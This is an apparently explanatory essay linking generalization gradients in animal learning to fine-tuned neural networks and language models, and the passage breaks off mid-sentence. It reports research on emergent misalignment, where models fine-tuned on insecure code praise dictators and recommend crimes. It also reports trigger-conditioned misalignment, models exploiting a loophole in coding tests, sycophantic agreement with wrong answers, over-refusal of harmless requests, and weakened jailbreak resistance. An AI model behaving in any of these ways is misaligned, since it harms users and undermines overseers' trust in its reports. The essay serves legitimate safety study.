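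*Individual differences during acquisition predict shifts in generalization* (2014) gives some support to the first of these. People learned to identify simulated birdsongs and then had to pick out a target song among others that differed in pitch. Those who had become moderately good during training were more likely to show a shift than those who had done poorly or very well, as one would expect if the shift appears and then fades as a learner improves. But the experiment compared different people at the end of training rather than following each person through it. A further analysis also found some people who shifted although their ability to hear the differences had barely changed. They had been very reluctant to report the target, so a single mechanism may not account for everyone.

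Responses are more uniform at the very start of training. In the worked example, the network first learns what the two lights have in common. The average of its two outputs approaches the correct value of 0.5 about nine times as fast as the difference between them approaches 1, so for a while it responds to both lights at similar, moderate strength. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is a general tendency. The optimal constant solution is the best output a network could give if it ignored its input, which for squared error is the average of the training targets.

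Rubruck and colleagues trained linear networks and image networks to assign items to a hierarchy of categories. Early in training, the networks gave nearly the same output for every item, close to the best single output for all of them. They proved that linear networks must go through this phase if they have bias terms, which are adjustable numbers that a layer adds regardless of the input. Correlations among the inputs can produce it without bias terms, as the overlap between the two lights does in the example. People who practiced the task over three days showed signs of the same early reliance on the average. A gradient measured at this stage would be almost flat, for a reason unrelated to the learner's ability to tell the stimuli apart.

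### Gradients inside image networks

Photographs have no ready-made scale, but we can record the activity of every unit in a network and use representational distance, which is the distance between the network's internal activations for two inputs. This looks like an advantage over inferring a psychological space from behavior.

Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, tried this with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. They trained it to sort 3,019 animal photographs into 15 classes. The animal was camouflaged in 1,825 of them. For held-out photographs, they reduced the activity of the last layer's 15 units, one per class, to a three-dimensional map. They then plotted the correct unit's activity against the photograph's distance from the center of its class on this map.

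The researchers first plotted activity against distance from the average position of the class, but the points split into two branches, with activity falling with distance along one and rising along the other. They then used a program to search the map for another center from which activity would fall steadily. Plotting distance from these "true centers" gave single, nearly straight curves. In a network trained only on clear photographs, camouflaged animals lay on the same lines, toward the lower end. That network correctly classified 83 percent of new clear photographs and 52 percent of camouflaged ones.

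The steady fall is weak evidence because the search chose centers that produced it. The straightness may also come partly from the method, because the response on the vertical axis is one of the 15 activities used to calculate the distances on the horizontal axis. Moving away from a point where that activity is high will therefore tend to lower it in proportion. The camouflage result is more informative because the search used only clear photographs, so it could not fit the centers to camouflaged ones.

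Rustom and colleagues contrast the straight lines in their networks' activations with the exponential and Gaussian curves found in animals, but the contrast depends on whether the response is taken to be an activation or a choice. A classifier usually turns activations into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If one unit's activation falls in a straight line with distance while the others stay constant, the odds of choosing its class fall exponentially. Straight lines in activations are therefore compatible with Shepard's law for choices, although Rustom and colleagues did not plot choices.

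The more recent *Generalization Gradients in Deep Vision Models* (Carstensen, Frankland and Favila, 2025) compared people's similarity judgments with representational distances in a diverse range of vision models, using the image sets from Marjieh and colleagues. When the judgments were plotted against the distances, every model gave the kind of curved gradient that Shepard described for most image sets, and some models gave it for all of them. The models also placed a significant number of image pairs further apart than people's judgments implied.

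The vertical axis here shows human judgments, so the finding is about how the networks represent distance, not how they behave. It suggests that researchers can use an off-the-shelf vision model to set the distance axis before they see the gradient, which addresses much of the worry about choosing a similarity measure afterward. The overestimated pairs would still distort the curve wherever they fell.

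### Far from the training data

The worked example's output fades to zero far from both lights because its Gaussian kernel does. At 500 nanometers it is already about 0.01. Other networks behave quite differently at such distances, and for years the theoretical results seemed to contradict each other.

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network is made up of straight pieces that join where units switch on or off. Because the network has a finite number of units, a straight path away from the training data eventually passes the last of these points, and beyond it the output rises or falls at a constant rate or stays flat. Xu and colleagues argued around 2020 that trained ReLU networks become linear soon after leaving the training range. In a classifier, a steadily growing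 gap between two output activities pushes the probability of one class toward 1, so the network can be most confident about inputs very unlike its training data.

According to Rubruck and colleagues, Kang and colleagues found that networks given out-of-distribution inputs reverted to the optimal constant solution. This can happen when an unfamiliar input activates few of the network's learned features, so the output depends mostly on the bias terms, which carry the average. On inputs far from its training data, the network then produces roughly the same output as it did at the start of training.

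The two results conflict less than they seem to, because inputs can become unfamiliar in different ways. Linear growth occurs when an input keeps getting larger in a direction the network's units respond to, as along an intensity dimension, whereas reversion occurs when the input's arrangement changes so much that the units stop responding, as along a dimension like hue. An image a thousand times too bright and a photograph of static are both out of distribution, but they may affect the network differently.

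The design of the network also affects how it extrapolates. Using the theory of very wide networks, *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that if a network includes layer normalization, which rescales the activities in a layer to a standard size, and trains until convergence, its output stays within limits however far the input is from the data. This holds for any training set. As an input grows in one direction, the activities before the normalization keep growing, but after it they approach a fixed pattern, so the output levels off. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, normalize their activities repeatedly, so the older picture of unlimited linear growth describes them poorly. However, the proof covers an idealized network, and a limit on the output doesn't determine which value it approaches.

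That value determines what the system does. A pigeon shown a stimulus far from its S+ mostly stops pecking, which is its baseline. A network that reverts to a constant returns to the average of its training targets, which can be high. If three quarters of the requests used to train the assistant in the earlier example were about burglary, the optimal constant is a 0.75 probability of refusal. The assistant would then refuse three quarters of very strange requests, whether they were harmful or not, and changing the proportions of the training examples would change that rate even if the examples themselves stayed the same.

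## Do language models have generalization gradients?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterward, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised dictators and recommended crimes. Broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples is called emergent misalignment.

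Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6 percent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A generalization gradient would make the rate vary between questions in this way. If the model has a gradient like the pigeon's, misaligned answers should become less frequent as questions get further from the training examples.

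### Harmful answers by distance

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for this decline in 12 combinations of model and training set. Their six models had 14 to 32 billion weights. The training sets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

The researchers chose their test questions from 2,000 prompts that people had sent to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. Many of these prompts leave little room for a harmful answer, so the researchers told a small model to act evil and kept the 822 prompts to which it gave clearly harmful replies.

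The researchers measured distance in the models before any fine-tuning. They ran each model on the training and test prompts and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each prompt. They then averaged the activations over the training prompts to get the center of the training set. A test prompt's distance from that center is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its activations and the average, so it is near 0 when the prompt activates the layer in nearly the same proportions as the average.

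After fine-tuning, the models answered the test prompts, and another language model, GPT-5.4, scored each answer for evilness from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each group. In all 12 settings, evilness tended to fall as distance grew. The Spearman correlation between distance and evilness, which is −1 when evilness always falls as distance grows, averaged −0.73. It was −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the training produced the decline.

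However, the correlation is across groups of prompts, and averaging 20 scores cancels most of the scatter between individual prompts. If the relation is linear and the scatter is independent, a correlation of −0.23 across single prompts becomes about −0.73 across groups of 20. Distance would then account for only about 5 percent of the variation between single prompts, even though it orders the groups well.

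In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) got better predictions for single questions by using more of the information in the activations. They measured how strongly each question's activations before fine-tuning pointed along 150 directions, then fitted a formula to predict the scores after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores. The original model's representation of a question therefore contains a good deal of information about how fine-tuning will change the answer, but reducing the representation to one distance loses much of that information.

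Li and colleagues reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each setting, which makes the average of −0.73 look better than it would with a layer chosen in advance. They did find negative correlations across many layers, so the slope itself doesn't depend on this choice. GPT-5.4's scores are also noisy, correlating at only about 0.6 with a human's on a sample of 200 responses. Random scoring errors would only weaken a slope, but errors that vary with distance could create one, for instance if GPT-5.4 rated bad advice as more evil than other bad answers.

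A more serious concern is that distance may be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. A request for advice leaves more room for harm than a request to translate a sentence, and for the three training sets that consist of advice, the more open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data. The flat curve of the untuned models doesn't remove this concern, because room for a harmful answer matters only once a model is inclined to give one. The models trained on insecure code are better evidence that distance itself matters. Their evilness still declined with distance, even though more open-ended prompts had no strong tendency to be closer to their training data.

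The result can also depend on how one measures distance. For Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned on insecure code, using straight-line distance instead of the angle reversed the result, and prompts further away drew more evil answers. Li and colleagues found that Gemma's activations pointed in nearly the same direction for all prompts but differed greatly in size. Straight-line distance therefore mostly measured size, and prompts with larger activations drew more evil answers. Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model allows for this, since a more intense stimulus can be further from the trained one and still overlap with it more. This is only one language model, and Li and colleagues leave open why the size of the activations should matter. Distance also largely failed to predict how scores changed when the researchers reworded a question.

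### The format of the training data and its duration

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people who ask for help with a programming problem. The code format produced less misalignment than the advice format, lowering the rate by 52.5 percent on average. This is the direction a gradient predicts, because the test questions were ordinary conversational ones and training data should affect the answers more when it looks more like the questions.

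Zhang and colleagues examined an intermediate step in this process by comparing each prompt's activations before and after fine-tuning. Training prompts and test prompts shifted in similar directions. The more a test prompt had overlapped with the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more closely its shift resembled theirs, which is the kind of dependence a kernel describes. In one middle layer, this overlap explained about 84 percent of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3 percent for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26 percent.

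A single fixed kernel fits the course of training less well. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 publicly available models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, had learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40 but showed no detectable misalignment on other subjects. Misalignment increased sharply after that.

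With a fixed kernel and a single trained input, the output for every other input grows in proportion to the output for the trained one. A model that has learned 93 percent of the trained behavior should therefore already show 93 percent of the spread. The delay suggests that the kernel changes during training, or that the coding skill score stops rising while the weights continue to change. Results from Zhang and colleagues give some support to the second explanation. In most of their runs, misalignment kept growing as the training loss fell, even at low losses, where a skill score might have little room to improve.

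Only 2 of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models showed emergent misalignment in each of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Li and colleagues found their slopes in much smaller models, perhaps partly because they selected prompts that invite harmful answers and compared the results with untuned models instead of models trained on secure code. The selection of prompts does not explain the slope, because four models fine-tuned on insecure code still had an average correlation of −0.75 on all 2,000 original prompts. A gradient describes how misalignment is distributed where it occurs, but does not show whether a given model will develop it.

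### Similarity or a change of character?

Another account attributes the spread to the model's representation of who is speaking. People who write recklessly about one subject tend to write recklessly about others, so a model trained on human writing may represent recklessness as a trait of the speaker. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice would then strengthen that trait, or persona, and make the model's answers about money and politics more reckless too.

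Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same text twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. In four unrelated subject areas, these differences lay largely along the same few directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace. The overlap between subject areas was 657 times that expected from random directions.

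Fine-tuning on harmful examples made 27.7 percent of the model's judged answers broadly misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona component from the activations throughout the same fine-tuning, the rate was 0 percent. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the component to the original model, without fine-tuning, also produced misaligned answers, and the rate rose to 45.4 percent as Nadaf added more of the component.

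These experiments provide stronger evidence than a correlation because they change the suspected cause. But the model also failed to learn the harmful behavior in the subject it was trained on, with a measure of how well it had learned that behavior falling from 0.90 to 0. If training has no effect on the trained subject, finding no effect elsewhere is little evidence of how behavior spreads. Removing the component after ordinary fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so other parts of the network may also sustain it after training. All of the measurements come from one model.

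Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning does something other than switch on a general evil persona. When they instructed four untuned models to be evil, they found no consistent relation between evilness and distance. The correlations averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the models differed widely. For Olmo 3.1, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while for Gemma 3 it was +0.69 with the instruction. The comparison is evidence against a persona that affects all answers equally, but a persona could affect some answers more than others. Nadaf's fine-tuned model also varied by question, with rates from zero on some to nearly half on others.

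Another experiment by Li and colleagues fits less well with the idea of one shared representation. They calculated the direction in which fine-tuning had moved a model's activations toward misalignment. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. In the model trained on medical advice, removing the medical direction lowered misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent. Nadaf had found that code shared the persona subspace with the other subjects, but in a different model and before fine-tuning. Both findings can be true, because different training sets can change a shared representation in different ways.

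The similarity account is also incomplete, because it can predict where a behavior spreads but not which behavior it will be. The distances in Li and colleagues' study depend only on the prompts, so they would be the same if the training answers were good. Betley and colleagues found that the same insecure code caused much less misalignment when the prompts presented it as material for a security course. The persona account explains this easily, since a teacher who shows students flawed code isn't malicious. But the difference disappeared in Nadaf's smaller model, where the educational version led to misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time and the ordinary version 1.8 to 5.2 percent.

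### Varying topic and task separately

So far, "distance" has covered every way two prompts can differ. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated differences in topic from differences in task. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarizing one). They fine-tuned a model on harmful examples from one of the 12 combinations at a time and tested it on all 12.

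Misalignment spread more evenly across topics than across tasks. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring was more likely to misbehave when tutoring about finance than when summarizing a medical text. Misalignment also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because the assistant can tell someone directly what to do in both.

As with open-endedness, part of this difference may arise because some prompts offer more opportunity for a harmful answer. Askin and colleagues had a language model label 240 prompts by how readily they allowed a coherent but harmful answer. Prompts with higher labels tended to draw more misaligned answers, even though the labels were based on the prompts alone.

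Askin and colleagues' artificial data set is closer to an experiment with colored lights because they built the similarities into it. Its topics were sets of meaningless symbols with rules for arranging them, and its tasks were rules for picking an answer from a sequence. Each task had two valid answers, for example the last item in the sequence or the first. They trained a small network from scratch, taught it to give one kind of answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the other kind for a single combination of topic and task.

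The new kind of answer spread further to similar topics and tasks than to dissimilar ones, and changing the task reduced it more than changing the topic. This suggests that a gradient doesn't require anything like a human persona, since the symbols don't describe speakers. The network might still have developed a general switch between the two kinds of answer, which could play a similar role.

Harmless behavior spread differently from harmful behavior in the models trained on ordinary language. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on harmless answers from one topic and task, misalignment fell to nearly zero in most cases, whichever task they used. If spread depended only on a fixed similarity between prompts, harmful and harmless behavior should spread equally far. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training explains the difference. Earlier training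 can also change an animal's gradient, as it did in pigeons that had already learned other discriminations.

### What would separate the accounts

The similarity and persona explanations are compatible in principle. A kernel measures how similar two prompts are by adding up the features they share. A representation of the speaker that is active for nearly every prompt would add a roughly constant amount to this sum, while topic and task would add less as prompts get further from the training data. Misalignment would then decline at first and level off above its original rate.

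If spread depends only on similarity, it should return to that original rate for prompts far enough from the training data. Researchers could test this with distant prompts that allow equally harmful answers as the near ones do. The rank correlations of Li and colleagues show that evilness tends to fall with distance, but not whether it levels off.

Another test would weaken the persona component during fine-tuning instead of removing it, so that the model could still learn the narrow behavior. If the persona supplies the constant part, harmful answers should become rarer mainly for distant prompts. If it is one of many things that prompts share, the whole curve should shrink without much change in shape. The test should include models trained on insecure code, because the evidence for a common direction is weakest for them.

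### Why some contexts spread a behavior further

Developers often place instructions called a system prompt before a conversation, for instance to tell the model to act as a secretary. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how far behaviors learned under one system prompt spread to the same kind of question under another.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, using two base models, 15 system prompts and four behaviors. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They define narrowness as the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. If a model mentions goblins in 60 percent of answers under the training prompt and in an average of 10 percent under the others, its narrowness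 is 50 points.

Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each system prompt moved the model's activations from their state with no system prompt, when the model acts as a general helpful assistant. They call this the default persona. The spread was narrower when the training prompt was further from the default. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's abstract mistakenly links narrowness to similarity with the default, but its results and plots both show that narrowness increases with distance.

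A symmetric gradient does not predict this. In such a gradient, spread depends only on the distance between the training and test contexts, which is the same in both directions. A behavior should therefore spread from context A to context B as easily as from B to A, and their distances from a third context shouldn't matter. The correlation alone does not rule out a symmetric gradient, because if the default lies in the middle of the other contexts, a prompt near the default is also closer to those contexts on average.

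The difference between the two directions is harder to reconcile with symmetry. After Zhao and colleagues trained a model without a system prompt to mention goblins, it mentioned them in 40 percent of its answers under a different prompt. After they trained it under that kind of prompt instead, it mentioned goblins in 64 percent of its answers under the same kind of prompt, but in an average of only 0.4 percent under the others.

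The error-correction rule can produce such an asymmetry. Suppose that every context activates a shared input at a strength of 1, and that a system prompt also activates an input specific to that prompt. Training without a system prompt raises the shared weight to 1, so the output becomes 1 in every context. Training under a system prompt whose specific input has a strength of 2 leads to weights of 0.2 for the shared input and 0.4 for the specific one. The output is then 1 under that prompt and only 0.2 everywhere else. If the specific input had a strength of 1, the output elsewhere would be 0.5. When the training prompt is more distinctive, and so further from the default, less of the behavior carries over to other contexts because of cue competition between the two inputs, like that between the lit key and the tone.

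Zhao and colleagues found a similar division inside the networks. They replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at certain points in the text with those of the original model. When a behavior had stayed narrow, replacing the activations at the system prompt reduced it more than replacing those at the markers that open the assistant's turn. Replacing the activations at the markers had the larger effect when the behavior had spread widely. These markers are the same in every context, so they could act as the shared input.

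Zhao and colleagues also moved a training context closer to the default. They used unrelated web text to train a model to give the same answers under a prompt describing a playful mentor as it gave without a system prompt. This reduced the distance from the default by 94 percent. When they then trained three of the behaviors under the playful prompt, narrowness fell from 26 to 6 points for agreeing with wrong answers and from 18.5 to about 0 for cheating on tests, but only from 62 to 51 for the goblin behavior. They therefore use distance to rank contexts, not to estimate how far a particular behavior will spread.

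### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

The goblin experiments imitate something that happened in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52 percent. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked the model to be playful. This personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were almost 80 times as common per response with this personality as without it.

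OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning. In 76.2 percent of the data sets the company examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions increased under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

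Equal proportional increases can be very different in absolute terms. If mentions of goblins rise from 80 to 160 per 10,000 answers under the Nerdy prompt and from 1 to 2 elsewhere, both rates double, but the first rises by 80 and the second by only 1. The figures are therefore compatible with a steep drop between the two contexts.

The later spread is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in its fine-tuning data and describes a feedback loop in which models' own answers are used for further fine-tuning. Once answers with goblins enter the training data for ordinary conversations, those conversations no longer show how far the habit spreads by itself. The samples from reinforcement learning are better evidence, because OpenAI applied the reward under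 only one prompt and tracked the rate of goblin mentions both with and without it.

Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins under the first sentence of the same Nerdy prompt, but without this loop. The habit mostly stayed under that sentence, with the narrowness of 62 points mentioned above. This makes it more plausible that reused answers were important to the habit's spread in ChatGPT. But their models were much smaller and were fine-tuned on examples, whereas the habit in ChatGPT began with reinforcement learning.

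### Refusing harmless requests

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes also refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. This over-refusal has the form of a generalization gradient. The harmful requests are the S+ for refusing, and the programmer's question is a nearby test stimulus. If a network represents the question partly by the word "kill," that representation may be close to those of harmful requests despite the difference in meaning.

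If refusals follow a gradient, a model should refuse harmless requests less often as their activations get further from those of the requests it was trained to refuse. Testing this would require requests that are all equally harmless. Otherwise, the requests closest to the training examples would tend to be more dangerous, and a model whose refusals accurately tracked danger would produce the same curve.

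Behavior that a language model learns in its default context can persist despite an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B normally refused every harmful request, and it still refused about 24 percent under a system prompt that told it to accept all requests. After fine-tuning without a system prompt taught it to accept harmful requests, it accepted 26 percent of them even under a prompt that told it to refuse. A short instruction is therefore unlikely to always correct over-refusal.

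Discrimination training suggests that developers could instead add harmless look-alikes with helpful answers, so that the model learns which differences matter. Zhang and colleagues interpret their results similarly, suggesting that when training examples aren't varied and distinct enough, models fail to learn where a response should stop applying.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of such a contrast on other behaviors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with a fixed phrase, the trigger, in the system prompt of every example. They then asked the model general questions with and without the trigger. In a second version, they also penalized changes to the model's answers when there was no system prompt. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

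| Trigger | No contrast: with trigger | No contrast: without trigger | Contrast: with trigger | Contrast: without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 57.1 | 48.8 | 68.8 | 3.3 |
| Code string | 60.7 | 49.3 | 61.3 | 4.6 |
| Date | 60.8 | 40.3 | 59.5 | 2.1 |
| Unusual persona | 67.0 | 27.7 | 61.1 | 2.4 |

The results resemble those of Jenkins and Harrison, in which a constant tone gained strong control over pecking only when it was contrasted with silence. Similarly, a number that appeared in every training example had little control over misalignment until the penalty trained the model to distinguish its presence from its absence. The unusual persona gained some control even without this contrast, as the tone did for pigeons that worked in the dark.

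Examples can serve the same purpose as a penalty. When Zhao and colleagues mixed the original model's ordinary answers into the goblin training of Qwen3-4B, goblin mentions fell from 39 to 4 percent under other prompts and rose from 56 to 63 percent under the training prompt. The added answers made the boundary much sharper without weakening the trained behavior. However, these experiments varied the system prompt. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one differs in the request itself, which may be a harder difference to learn.

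Restraint can also spread too far. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving coding problems but left a loophole that let it earn full reward without a correct solution. Under the training prompt, it exploited the loophole in 50 percent of its answers. Penalizing changes in the model's behavior when it had no system prompt reduced this to 0.2 percent, even under the training prompt, where the loophole still earned full reward. They suggest that the penalty kept the model from trying the loophole often enough for the reward to reinforce it. This spread was useful for reducing cheating, but if helpful answers to harmless look-alikes spread in the same way, the model would also refuse fewer harmful requests. Developers who use such contrasts need to measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

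## Does training on contrasts push models past their rewarded examples?

Zhao and colleagues trained contrasts between contexts, whereas preference pairs contrast two answers to the same prompt. If training on preference pairs produces something like peak shift, the model's answers should move past the chosen answer, away from the rejected one.

### How direct preference optimization works

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method of training on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a shortcut. The usual method had been to train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make a language model score highly on it. A penalty kept the language model close to a frozen copy of its original self, called the reference. The best model under this penalty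 gives each answer y a probability π(y) proportional to

π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability in the reference, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant.

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the margin m and the loss L are

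m = log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)),

L = log(1 + e^(−βm)).

At the start the model equals its reference, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Each training step pushes y⁺ up and y⁻ down with a force proportional to 1/(1 + e^(βm)). This fraction is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when βm reaches 2, and 0.007 when βm reaches 5. It never reaches zero, so DPO, unlike the error-correction rule, has no target at which learning stops. A smaller β lets the model move further before the force weakens. For βm to reach 2, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must grow about 55-fold if β is 0.5, and more than 10¹⁷-fold if β is 0.05.

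The chosen answer corresponds to the S+ and the rejected answer to the S−, but the contrast is now between the learner's own responses. A pigeon shows a peak shift only if the experimenter presents the right color, while a language model generates its own answers, so any shift appears in ordinary use. The probabilities of all possible answers must also add up to 1, so one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely, whereas a pigeon can peck more at one light without pecking less at another when the lights appear separately. The loss also compares both answers in a single step, much as Honig's pigeons saw both stimuli at once, and those pigeons showed no peak shift. The animal findings are therefore a weaker guide here than they were for contrasts between inputs.

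The arithmetic of networks still suggests a shift. Because each step pushes the two answers with equal force in opposite directions, a network with a fixed kernel k changes its score for any other answer z by

C[k(z, y⁺) − k(z, y⁻)],

where C grows as training continues. This is Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model with a growing multiplier. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a rough version of the pattern. After one step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely and so did answers with a similar meaning, while unrelated answers hardly changed.

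### Three bold sections over two

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used the number of sections with bold headings, which a program can count. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, write answers with an exact number of these sections, then trained the same model on pairs of those answers. Because one model wrote both answers in a pair, they differed in little besides the number of bold sections. The training prompts asked for bold sections without saying how many. After one pass through 16,384 examples, the researchers counted the bold sections in the model's answers to new prompts.

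| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| Imitation of answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| Imitation of answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Imitation of answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |

Both contrasts moved the model past the chosen number, away from the rejected one. Swapping the two reversed the direction, as it did for Huff and colleagues' rats. When the answers in a pair had equal numbers, almost nothing changed. In one example, the count rose from 5 to 89 because the model had started bolding single words. This looks more like the rising gradient for loudness than the displaced peak for hue.

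The 81.1 figure may overstate the usual effect. Geng and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and β and kept the one that performed best on held-out prompts. If "best" meant the most bold sections, 81.1 is closer to the largest overshoot they could get than to a typical one.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with peak shift, since imitating answers with 9 sections led to 24.6 even though the training included no rejected answers. A language model continues from what it has already written, so each bold heading may make another more likely, and a small initial increase could grow as the answer gets longer. The contrast in the DPO runs clearly set the direction of the change, but this feedback may explain much of its size.

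### Weak answers over weaker ones

The bold sections were a toy case of the delta learning hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality (the delta) between two answers, even if the better answer is no better than what the model already writes.

Geng and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs and removed the answers from the strongest models. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. They then built pairs in which the model's own answers were chosen and those of a 3B model from the same family were rejected. Training on these pairs raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but copying the chosen answers is unlikely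 to explain it, because the model had written them itself.

In the large-scale version, the chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which averaged 57.5 on 11 benchmarks, and the rejected ones came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which averaged 45.8. Training on these pairs raised the average of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly developed model, from 57.2 to 63.4. The developers' own preference data, which used answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge, raised it to 63.0.

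The model did not surpass its teachers on every benchmark, though its average score can give the impression that it did. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 31.2 to 42.6, but Qwen 3B scored 63.1, so it was learning from a stronger model. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 83.4, above Qwen 3B's 77.7. About a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers.

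Geng and colleagues also paired seven Qwen models of different sizes in all 21 possible ways. Performance after training grew with the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then leveled off. Training the student to prefer the largest model's answers to those of the next two sizes down made it worse. This seems to contradict the idea that close pairs produce the largest shift, but the close pairs also had less reliable labels, because the larger model's answer is more often the worse one when two models are close in quality.

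Their theory uses logistic regression, a simple classifier that divides the input space with a flat boundary. Let θ* be the weights of a perfect classifier, and let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines between θ* and the weights of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. With both teachers' weights scaled to length 1, training moves the student along the line

θ₀ + λ(θ_c − θ_r),

where λ grows with each step. Since α_c is larger than α_r, the difference between the teachers points partly toward θ*, however poor both are. The student improves at first if

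(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀E,

where E is the overlap between the student's errors and the difference between the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, E is usually close to zero.

The guarantee is modest, as working through one of their examples shows. The student is right 80 percent of the time and the teachers 70 and 60 percent. If all three make unrelated errors, the best possible value of λ raises the student's accuracy only to about 80.2 percent. If training continues indefinitely, the student becomes the difference between its teachers, and its accuracy falls to 57 percent, below both of theirs. The student moves in the trained direction throughout, but its accuracy improves only at first.

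Pairs also differ in unintended ways. After training on the two Qwen models' answers, the Tülu model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because the larger Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. But training on answers from two Llama models also lowered resistance, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama was more resistant than the smaller one. Geng and colleagues also suspect the prompts that all the data sets shared, which are a better explanation for the drop after the Llama training.

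Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine such unintended differences in general. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, any habit that differs between them helps to predict the label. Someone who looked only for that habit would guess the chosen answer with probability

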